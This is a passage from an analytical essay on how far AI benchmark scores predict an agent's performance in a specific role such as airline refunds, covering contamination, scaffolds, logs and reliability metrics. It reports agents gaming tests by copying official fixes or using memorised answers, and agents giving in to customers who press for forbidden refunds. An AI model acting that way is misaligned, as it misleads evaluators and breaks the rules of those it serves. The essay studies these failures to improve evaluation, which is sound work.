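In its first audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem in SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5 was given the official solution, so a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of some solutions or problem reports. Google's model gave the exact line numbers of one fix after receiving only the problem's ID.

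OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an option that the problem report does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail, apparently learned from the release notes, that the software gained this option around version 4.1. This shows that contamination can turn a failure into a pass, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points it adds to a model's score.

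Contamination is less worrying when remembering the benchmark's tasks helps with the job. A programmer who remembers how someone fixed a public bug may fix a similar one faster. But a refund agent gains nothing from having memorised τ-bench's customers, because it will never deal with them in the job.

An agent may also find the answers during the test. In the Northwestern study, an agent with web access fetched the official repair within its first four actions, and another agent found an earlier related fix in the project's history and copied it almost line for line. The researchers considered searching the history reasonable because a human developer would do the same, but a buyer learns little from such a success about how the agent handles new bugs. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from project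 histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Keeping some tasks secret or testing models on newly written ones helps with both problems. GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues mention that models did markedly worse on new questions similar to those in the set, which probably indicates contamination.

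### Scaffolds and providers

Even when the tasks are sound and no model has seen them, a score depends on the setup. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold altered results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These results and Starace's 28-point gap on GAIA suggest that a difference of several points between two models means little unless both ran in the same scaffold.

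Using the same scaffold for both models doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may suit one of them better. In ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as managing emails and bills, GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a scaffold called Pi but lost to it in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, a second-hand account of the results, also reports that the choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of scaffold. But when two models are close, the scaffold can determine which one scores higher, so a buyer should prefer results from the scaffold it intends to use.

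The score also depends on the provider, the company that runs the model on its servers. Epoch AI tested several models through different providers on a set of difficult science questions, and every model's score varied between providers. Some providers cut answers short or rejected requests when they were busy, and one ignored the setting for how much a model should reason. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers, which it does not do in its usual evaluations, so the differences are probably larger than those on its own leaderboard. An airline's customers would still see a rejected request as a failure, though.

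Agents pose an additional difficulty because they must write requests to tools in a precise format. The programmer Simon Willison explains that models learn particular conventions for these requests in training, and that small mistakes by a provider can cause unpredictable failures that are hard to diagnose. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through MiniMax's own interface than through a commonly used standard one. MiniMax has an interest in promoting its interface, but the reported difference is larger than most of the gaps buyers would use to choose between leading models.

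Simple question-and-answer tests are less sensitive to the setup. Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with one model on the same science questions and got scores from 74 to 80 per cent, a range that could easily be due to chance. It also found that most developers' reported scores on this test were close to its independent results. Scores on question-and-answer tests are therefore easier to trust than the scores of agents that use tools.

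### Reading the logs

A log records the instructions an agent received, the steps it took and the result it produced. Reading it can often show why the agent passed or failed, which a score cannot. Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated this on τ-bench's airline tasks with agents built on 13 models.

They began with tasks that almost no agent passed, particularly those where the more capable agents did worse than the others. This pattern suggests a fault in the task, because a better agent should rarely do worse on a sound one. They then used language models to review the logs and assess whether the grader should have accepted each result, and they checked every question by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy; in eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous; and in the other eight, the database or the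 grading was wrong.

The researchers had scored the agents by how likely they were to pass a task five times in a row. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent, which implies that the agents averaged below 2 per cent on those tasks. Since the search began with tasks that agents failed, removing tasks found this way was bound to raise the score, and the increase alone is not evidence that they were faulty. The judgement that they were faulty depends on the researchers' reading of each task. A separate group had already found many of the same faults, which makes the result more convincing.

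Together with the 38 per cent score for empty responses, this means that τ-bench scores could be too high for a useless agent and too low for a good one. These errors do not cancel out, because they affect different agents.

Logs also contain failures that matter for a particular role. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Holding to policy under pressure is one of the refund agent's critical capabilities, so the logs would have been more useful than the scores to an airline choosing between these two old models.

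Nobody can read thousands of long logs, and the language models used to read them make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply to this objection that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that people can check a sample of the models' judgments. This seems right for a question such as whether the agent paid a forbidden refund, but it is less convincing for questions about an agent's intentions, where even human readers may disagree. For the airline, reading 50 logs of failed refund tasks would take perhaps a day or two and would probably be worth it.

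### Whether repair is enough

Researchers have already fixed some of these faults, and a defender of benchmarks could argue that they can fix the rest. Zhu and colleagues helped to correct CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader had looked for the command "SLEEP" in the database's log, so an agent could pass by including the word anywhere, even if the database never paused. This correction and one other reduced the benchmark's overstatement of agents' success by 33 percentage points. Before running SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes each project's later history and blocks internet access so that agents cannot look up the repair.

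It would also help if every leaderboard published an audit trail, as Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful to a buyer, who could see whether A still beats B without the doubtful tasks.

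Known faults in a benchmark are usually repairable, and a fault that lowers every agent's score equally leaves the ranking intact. But contamination favours models trained on the answers, and a scaffold can favour one model over another. A buyer therefore can't assume that the faults left the ranking unchanged unless someone has rescored the agents without them.

Repair also has to continue for as long as people use the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified was a repaired version, and OpenAI concluded about 18 months later that the repair was inadequate. Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, particularly as agents become more capable. New models may also have been trained on tasks that were not in earlier models' training data. A clean audit from last year is therefore limited evidence about this year's agents.

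A repaired benchmark may also become too easy. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument that works only within a limited range. If the tasks are too hard or too easy for two models, their scores will be nearly the same even if their abilities differ. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, so models can quickly move beyond the range in which a benchmark is useful.

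Even within that range, equal scores don't make two models interchangeable. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds that models with similar accuracy can disagree in ways that affect the conclusions of scientific research. Even if a set of tasks had no flaws, two refund agents could each pass 80 per cent of it but fail different tasks, and the airline would need to know which tasks each agent failed.

Finally, a repaired τ-bench would still measure how well an agent serves simulated customers under one fictional airline's rules. The manager's airline has different rules, tools and passengers, so fixing the benchmark cannot establish that the agent with the highest score would also do best there.

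## Whether a general score predicts performance in a particular role

Even if a benchmark is sound, a high score helps the airline's manager only if the second premise is also true, that the ability carries over to the refund role. There is a reasonable argument that it usually does, because models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others.

### The case for a general ability

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). If a mathematics test predicts coding this well, it might also predict performance in customer service.

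Human test scores show a similar but weaker pattern. According to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, people's scores on different cognitive tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. A single general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in 39 models released since 2019 and found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

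Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum captured about half of that variation, and every benchmark listed had a positive weight. Studies differ on the number of factors, however. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one that found only a general factor with another that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

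Prunty and colleagues' suitability scores seem to extend the argument to jobs. At the default settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of six systems on all 18 work activities, from coding to building rapport. When the researchers varied how much a system's strengths could make up for its weaknesses, Gemini lost first place on only one activity, administration, and only at the most extreme setting. A manager might conclude from these results that one model is the best choice for every role.

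But the researchers calculated these scores from benchmark results and employees' ratings of importance, without observing any of the systems at work. Since the employees gave most weight to the same few abilities for almost every activity, the formula was bound to produce similar rankings across activities. The four weaker systems still changed places sometimes. GPT-4o mini, for example, ranked first among them for building rapport. One system had a clearly stronger profile on the benchmarks, but the manager wants to know whether that profile carries over to work, and the researchers assumed that it does.

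### The same dispute about people

Psychologists who study hiring spent much of the twentieth century on a very similar question. The older view was that the same test would predict performance well in one workplace and badly in another, even when the jobs looked alike, so each employer had to check the test's validity against the performance of its own staff.

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued in 1977 that much of this variation was chance. If the true correlation between test scores and job performance were 0.25 everywhere, an employer who studied 70 employees could easily find any correlation from about 0.03 to 0.47. Two employers might reach opposite conclusions about the same test. By pooling many studies, Schmidt and Hunter concluded that tests of general mental ability predict performance across a very wide range of jobs. Their 1998 review, *The Validity and Utility of Selection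 Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the correlation at 0.51.

That figure includes a correction for restriction of range. Employers can observe the performance only of people they hired. If they hired mostly high scorers, their staff's scores vary little, and the test looks less predictive than it would among all applicants. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that earlier researchers had corrected too much. Many of the studies had tested existing employees whose employers had not used the test to select them, so their scores were less restricted than the correction assumed. The revised estimates were 0.31 for general ability, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions.

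Schmidt and Hunter's point about chance gives a buyer of agents reason not to conclude from a small trial that a role is too unusual for general scores to be relevant. But on the revised figures, some methods built around the job predict performance better than a general test does.

The comparison makes AI benchmarks look better than it should, for two reasons. Schmidt and Hunter could draw on decades of research into how well people did their jobs, and nobody has comparable records for agents. General tests also work for people partly because employers can take basic abilities for granted, but they cannot assume that an agent has them.

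### Choosing between close candidates

A correlation across many models is little help in comparing two models with similar scores. Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend on the range of models compared. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). The airline isn't considering GPT-2 XL, but including models like it raises the correlation, because almost any test would rank them below Claude Opus 4.5.

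A simple model shows how much the gap between two agents matters. Let r be the correlation between the general score and performance in the role, and suppose that both follow a bell curve. If agent A leads agent B by d standard deviations on the general score, the probability that A is also better in the role is

P = Φ( r × d / √(2(1 − r²)) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores of all the models are spread. The table uses 0.73, Epoch AI's figure for how well benchmarks predict each other, and 0.31, the revised figure for general ability and human job performance. Nobody knows the right figure for an agent in a refund role.

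| A's lead on the general score | Probability that A is better in the role, r = 0.73 | Probability that A is better in the role, r = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 93% | 68% |
| 1 standard deviation | 77% | 59% |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 56% | 52% |

A is very probably the better choice if its lead is large and the correlation is high. But most arguments about leaderboards are about small leads, where the manager would do little better by following the leaderboard than by tossing a coin, even at the higher correlation.

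The correlation may also be much lower for some kinds of work. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) cites a comparison of six varied agent benchmarks in which the rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Without data on refunds, the airline cannot know which end of that range applies to it.

Newer models sometimes do worse than older ones. OdysseyBench tests agents on office work that continues over several simulated days. On its 302 hardest tasks, OpenAI's o3 succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time and the newer GPT-5 56.0 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model outperforms the newer GPT-5 model*. On the other 300 tasks, o3 led by 56.2 to 54.0 per cent. Gaps of this size could be partly chance, and the researchers did not specify how much reasoning they allowed GPT-5. Even so, these results give a company no evidence that upgrading from o3 to GPT-5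 would improve its office agent.

### Work that the benchmarks leave out

How well a general score predicts performance in a particular role depends on why models that do well on one benchmark do well on others. Epoch AI's analysis describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on each of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but in a contingent world, even a model with a high average may do poorly in an unusual role that its developer has not trained it for.

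The evidence for either world is weak. Besides the general component, Epoch AI found a second, much smaller one that was only borderline significant. Several Claude models scored high on this component, and high scores went with strength on agent tasks and weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. The result also gives the airline a reason to look at the individual scores behind the average, since a refund agent doesn't need advanced mathematics.

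If abilities are partly separate, it matters which ones the benchmarks sample. The twelve benchmarks that carry most of the weight in Epoch AI's general component are mainly about science, mathematics, programming and puzzles, and none has an agent deal with a customer. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in the American O\*NET catalogue. It recommends that designers cover more domains and skills, make tasks more realistic and complex, and score performance in finer detail. Wider coverage would help a buyer whose occupation is missing, but even a benchmark that covered every occupation would contain few tasks from any single role.

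An agent's advantage can also depend on whether someone has already written instructions for the task. MacAgentBench contains 676 tasks for agents that operate a Mac. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7 per cent of them in a scaffold called OpenClaw, but only 39.2 per cent when it had to work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. OpenClaw comes with a library of written instructions for common chores. On tasks covered by these instructions, OpenClaw raised Claude's success rate from 55.9 to 89.4 per cent. On the other tasks the advantage disappeared, and most models did worse in OpenClaw than with the plain setup.

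A buyer comparing the headline scores would have expected a large gain from OpenClaw. An airline whose refund procedure is not in any library might get no gain, or even a loss. The airline could write its own recipe, but it would then have to test the agent with that recipe.

The difficulty of a benchmark's tasks matters as well as their subject. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out in *On the Measure of a Model* that two models can have the same average score even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. A role made up mostly of routine refunds needs the second model. General benchmarks tend to contain few routine tasks, since these do not separate the leading systems. Dhar et al. also found that models' ranking on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often used as a test of intelligence, does not match their rankings in human preference ratings and on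 practical tasks such as extracting names from text.

### Rankings on hidden tasks

One way to test whether a ranking carries over is to rank agents on public tasks and then give them new ones. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on industrial maintenance that did this. Agents had to investigate faults in equipment such as chillers and draw up work orders. Every team used the same language model, so the competition compared instructions and scaffolds. The organisers scored entries on 11 public scenarios and later on 11 hidden ones, which involved types of equipment the teams had not seen.

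One track tested the agents' plans. Among its 20 entries, public and hidden scores had a rank correlation of 0.69, although the average score dropped from 54.0 to 42.7. The other track tested how well agents carried out a fixed plan. Among its 13 entries, the correlation was −0.13, so a high public score did not predict a high hidden one. The public leader's score fell from 72.7 to 45.5 per cent, while two other teams' scores rose from 45.5 to 63.6 per cent.

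This is weak evidence because there were only 11 scenarios. Each is worth about nine points, so the leader apparently went from eight successes to five and the two others from five to seven. A few lucky or unlucky runs could cause those changes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to +0.45. Teams could also enter many times, and the organisers kept each team's best public score, which favours entries that got lucky. The organisers conclude that public standing does not predict hidden performance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, from some of the same researchers, more cautiously calls the result for carrying out plans "suggestive only". Eleven tasks seem too few to choose an agent by, whether or not the ability carries over.

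*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes ranking agents by what it calls predictive validity, the correlation between their ranks on the tasks used for scoring and their ranks on other tasks. It describes three tests of increasing severity:

- holding back a random share of the tasks
- ranking agents on all but one category of task and checking the order on the category left out
- rewording the tasks without changing their meaning, for example by renaming equipment or adding irrelevant details

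An airline could easily copy the second test by ranking agents on flight changes, baggage questions and cancellations, then checking whether the same order holds for refunds. If it does, the manager has some reason to expect the ranking to hold for new kinds of work at the same airline.

The paper also sketches a combined score:

PV = α × (average score) − β × (variation in rank across the three tests) − γ × (spread of scores across tasks)

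The researchers have not settled the weights α, β and γ or the exact form, and the last term, which penalizes spread in an agent's scores, needs more thought. They measure spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the scores a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranked list. On pass-or-fail tasks, this range is 0 for an agent that passes more than three-quarters of the tasks or fewer than a quarter, so the term penalizes agents in the middle but not the weakest ones.

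The researchers state what would count against their position. For instance, their concern would not apply if public and hidden ranks generally had a correlation of 0.85 or more. They consider the existing evidence too limited to confirm their view and propose a controlled study.

Even excellent predictive validity in this sense would show only that one set of test tasks predicts another. The hidden scenarios came from the same organisers and ran in the same kind of test environment as the public ones. Success on hidden refund tasks would not show how the agent treats passengers who behave unlike the simulated ones, or whether the airline's employees catch its mistakes.

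### Comparing scores with expert judgement

Evidence from outside the benchmark is better, though scarce. METR studied whether a model that scores 60 per cent on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60 per cent of the problems that software projects face. It had four maintainers review 296 repairs written by AI and say whether they would accept each one or request changes. Maintainers do not always agree, so METR also had them review repairs written by people and used the results to adjust for inconsistent judgements.

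The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. After the adjustment, the agents' rate of acceptable repairs was about half their benchmark scores, so an agent that scored 60 per cent might produce acceptable repairs for about 30 per cent of the problems. The maintainers objected to poor code quality and damage to other code, but The Decoder reports that many of the rejected repairs had not fixed the problem.

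METR's result probably understates how useful the agents would be to a programmer, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would have. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the exact gap may not apply to current models. The maintainers' decisions were hypothetical, so the study measured expert judgement of the repairs and did not record how the repairs performed in use.

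The study casts more doubt on the level of the scores than on the ranking. If maintainers rejected half of every agent's passing repairs, all the scores would halve and the order would stay the same. A buyer could still use the leaderboard to choose an agent, but not to estimate how much checking its work would need. METR also found evidence, though weaker, that the share of repairs maintainers accept has risen more slowly than benchmark scores. If so, the benchmark overstates newer agents' lead over older ones.

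A benchmark can include this kind of judgement. FrontierCode, which the AI company Cognition published in June 2026, tests whether a maintainer would accept the code. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each writing its tasks and marking criteria. Its scores should therefore better reflect the standards of software projects. An organisation with unusual coding standards would still have to check whether an agent's code meets them.

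*First, Do NOHARM* (2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which primary-care doctors had consulted specialists. Experts rated the possible actions in each case for benefit and harm. The models' safety correlated only moderately (0.61 to 0.64) with their results on existing AI and medical-knowledge benchmarks. The worst model made severely harmful recommendations in about 22 per cent of cases. Roughly three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test.

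A correlation of about 0.6 is useful for avoiding the worst models, but it leaves over half of the variation in safety unexplained. It also covers a broad range of models, so it would probably be lower among the few best, which are the ones a hospital would consider. Like METR's study, NOHARM relies on expert judgement. No patient received the models' advice, so the study could not measure how often a doctor would have corrected it.

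Even accuracy on a role's own task can leave out something the employer cares about. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents audit patient records in 750 cases, for instance to determine whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence in it. The researchers then looked for the cheapest way to bring the combined system to 76 per cent reliability by sending some verdicts to a human reviewer.

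Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. To reach the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its cases and Claude Sonnet 5 of only 29.6 per cent, a difference of about 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. GPT-5.4 would rank first on a leaderboard, but a hospital paying clinicians to do the reviews would probably prefer Claude Sonnet 5. The result comes from one workflow and one way of choosing cases for review, so the agents could compare differently on refunds.

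### Realistic work suites

Developers of newer benchmarks have responded to these criticisms by using tasks closer to real jobs. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine sectors and compares a model's work with that of an industry professional. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons, and OpenAI's own GPT-5 did so in 38.8 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. OpenAI gains some credibility by publishing results in which a competitor's model beat its own.

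One GDPval task is to answer an email from a dissatisfied customer who wants to return something. Writing a good email is a small part of the airline's role, even though the task sounds very close to it. The refund agent also has to find the right booking, look up who paid, apply the fare rules and decide whether to send the money. A judge comparing two emails might prefer the warmer one, even if it promises a refund that the airline doesn't owe.

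*JobBench* (2026) makes a broader criticism of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether agents can complete whole freelance projects. It objects that such suites choose their tasks mainly for economic value. This is reasonable for studying how AI might affect the economy, but it does not help much with assessing an agent for a particular role, because the most harmful failures do not necessarily occur in the most valuable tasks.

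ShellBench, from November 2026, gives agents short requests and an untidy workspace of emails, calendars, receipts and spreadsheets. It has 100 tasks, and its designers ran 13 models in five scaffolds. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5 per cent of tasks at $1.01 per run, while GPT-6.1 Sol completed 61.4 per cent at 17 cents. The foundation behind ShellBench also develops OpenClaw, one of the five scaffolds, so it has an interest in how they compare. As a partial check, Google's Kaggle team ran the public tasks and helped to verify early results, according to the acknowledgements in *ShellBench* (2026).

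The breakdown of failures is more useful to the airline than the ranking. Omitted information accounted for 51 per cent of incomplete tasks, and in 87 per cent of those cases the agent had already found that information. A refund agent with this weakness might read that a ticket is non-refundable and fail to tell the passenger or the employee who approves the payment.

ShellBench also scores safety separately. UA.News reports that 15.7 per cent of attempts broke at least one safety requirement. About 10 per cent of the attempts with a generally correct result also broke one, and a measure of task completion alone would have counted these as successes. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3 per cent of cases. This figure matters to the airline's manager because paying twice is on the airline's own list of failures, but it comes from a single task with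 household bills.

These suites address some of the objections to general scores, because their tasks resemble work, their materials are messier, and ShellBench's reports distinguish kinds of failure. But a personal assistant serves the person whose files it reads, while a refund agent serves strangers, some of whom want money they aren't owed. The suites also can't include the airline's $1,000 ceiling, its overnight payment system or the employee who has two minutes per request.

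### What a general score is good for

A general score is most useful for shortlisting, since the trial that follows should expose any bad agent on the shortlist. If the airline has 20 candidates and time to try only four, it should treat agents with similar scores as tied and choose among them by price, or by how well they run in its own scaffold. Given the ShellBench results, it would be odd to try GPT-6 Astra and leave out GPT-6.1 Sol because of a one-point difference.

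The shortlist is useful only if the benchmark has something in common with the role. For an agent that handles refunds, a test of tool use under a written policy is a better filter than a test of advanced mathematics. The scores also need to come from comparable setups and enough tasks that the ranking is not mostly luck.

Scores can also rule out weak candidates, and they are more reliable for this than for confirming strong ones. The refund role needs several basic skills at once, such as following written rules and calling tools correctly. An agent that often fails at one of these on a sound benchmark will probably fail at it in the role too, whereas one that passes may still lack a skill the benchmark didn't test. However, Epoch AI notes that a specialised model may score low on its general index despite being very capable in its own field. It would therefore be sensible for the manager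 to include a model built for customer service in the trial, even if its general score is too low to qualify.

In a few roles, a general score may be enough to choose an agent without a trial. If an agent only suggests wording to employees, who rewrite most of it anyway, the airline can pick a leading model and replace it if the staff complain, because mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice and correct. In the direct version of the refund role, mistakes are harmful and hard to notice or correct, so the airline has to see how the agent handles refunds before letting it pay them.

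## Average success and dependable performance

The third premise behind the manager's choice is that average success indicates dependable performance. If the tests resemble the airline's real conversations, the average is good enough to estimate how many conversations will go wrong next month. But it doesn't show which requests will fail, or whether two passengers with the same request will get the same answer.

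### Two agents that succeed nine times in ten

Suppose two refund agents each succeed 90 per cent of the time. The consistent agent always fails tasks with partly used tickets, which make up a tenth of the total, and always succeeds on the rest. The erratic agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task. A benchmark that runs each task once would give both agents a score of about 90 per cent.

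Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k attempts, averaged across tasks, and it can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. A consistent agent that always succeeds on nine-tenths of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 90 per cent. An erratic agent with an independent 90 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

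A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. The erratic agent does better on this measure, with a pass@8 of almost 100 per cent against the consistent agent's 90. Pass@k suits work in which someone can recognise the successful attempt and discard the rest, such as a programmer who runs tests on eight versions of a bug fix. It doesn't suit work such as issuing airline refunds, where each attempt takes effect immediately.

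To estimate pass^k for a task, a tester runs it n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Six successes in eight runs, for example, give a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54 per cent.

Real agents fall between the two extremes. In 2024, Yao and colleagues' GPT-4o agent passed about 61 per cent of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25 per cent. An agent that passed the same tasks every time would have stayed at 61 per cent, and one with the same chance on every task would have dropped to 2 per cent. In Toloka's more recent *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass^5 of 18 models on routine business tasks, at 52 per cent. Toloka sells data to AI developers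 and ran the test itself, so the figure is only a rough indication.

The consistent agent is easier to deploy because the airline can find out which cases it gets wrong. A modest test would show that it fails on partly used tickets, and the software could then send those cases to an employee and leave the other nine-tenths to the agent. Engineers could also reproduce the failure and perhaps fix it. No rule separates the erratic agent's safe cases from its unsafe ones, so an employee would have to check them all.

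Passengers can also exploit an erratic agent by asking again. If it grants a forbidden refund once in ten attempts, someone who opens eight chats has a 57 per cent chance of getting one. Asking again doesn't work on an agent that consistently refuses, but if a consistent agent mishandles partly used tickets, a fraudster who discovers this could exploit it every time until the airline reacts.

The erratic agent's one advantage is that repetition can correct its errors. If the software ran the refund decision three times before paying and followed the majority, the erratic agent would be right 97 per cent of the time, assuming its errors are independent. In the cases the consistent agent gets wrong, it would give the same wrong answer all three times. Consistent failure can also be unfair. If the tenth of cases it gets wrong all came from passengers who write poor English, those passengers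 would never get the right answer, however often they tried.

### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues built a broader framework from ideas about reliability that recur in aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and industrial process control. The framework has four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when nothing has changed? | Results, actions and costs across repeated runs |
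| Robustness | Does it cope with faults and superficial changes? | Success with and without tool faults, altered data formats and rephrased requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence indicate when it will fail? | Stated confidence and actual results |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | The frequency and severity of violations |

For consistency of results, they calculate

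outcome consistency = (1/T) × [(2p₁ − 1)² + (2p₂ − 1)² + … + (2p_T − 1)²]

where T is the number of tasks and p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of runs that succeed on each task. A task counts as 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and as 0 if it passes half the time. The consistent agent therefore scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.64.

With few runs, the formula overstates the consistency of an erratic agent, because chance alone produces some unanimous results. Over five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0. The formula also gives the maximum score for consistent failure, so the score means little without the average success rate.

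Each robustness metric divides the success rate under altered conditions by the normal success rate and caps the result at 1. An agent that passes 80 per cent of tasks normally and 60 per cent when they are reworded has a prompt robustness of 0.75.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, for example if it succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks for which it states 80 per cent confidence. To score calibration, the researchers group tasks by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so confidence unrelated to success scores 0.5.

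An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate badly. Suppose a refund agent is right 80 per cent of the time and states a confidence close to 80 per cent for every refund. Its calibration is excellent, but its confidence gives the airline no help in choosing which refunds to check. If an employee checked the fifth with the lowest confidence, they would see about a fifth of the errors. With perfect discrimination, that fifth would contain all of them. (The framework's overall predictability score uses the Brier score, which penalises both faults by averaging the squared differences between confidence and result.)

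For safety, the researchers subtract from 1 the product of probability and severity described earlier, so that a higher score is better:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

Overall reliability is the plain average of the three dimensions other than safety, which is left out so that the average cannot hide a rare catastrophe. GPT-5.5's results on τ-bench show how that could happen. It broke a rule in 6.4 per cent of runs, with an average severity of 0.6, which gives a safety score of 0.96. Since a medium violation counts as 0.5, at least one violation must have been of high severity. Yet including safety would have raised overall reliability from 0.89 to 0.90.

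### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after another group checked them for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where they could, the researchers set the models' temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness from the output.

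The agent was then tested under changed conditions. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users produce. The testing software made tool calls fail at random and changed formats, for instance from "14:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the records of the runs to find violations and judge their severity.

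Over the 24 months, average success rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. This is probably because τ-bench gives agents a small set of tools in a closed environment, while GAIA requires them to search the open web, where much more can go wrong. A refund role resembles τ-bench in this respect, which is mildly encouraging for the airline.

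The researchers publish results for individual agents on a dashboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The table combines three of its pages, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which cover models from March 2024, December 2025 and April 2026.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
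| Average success | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
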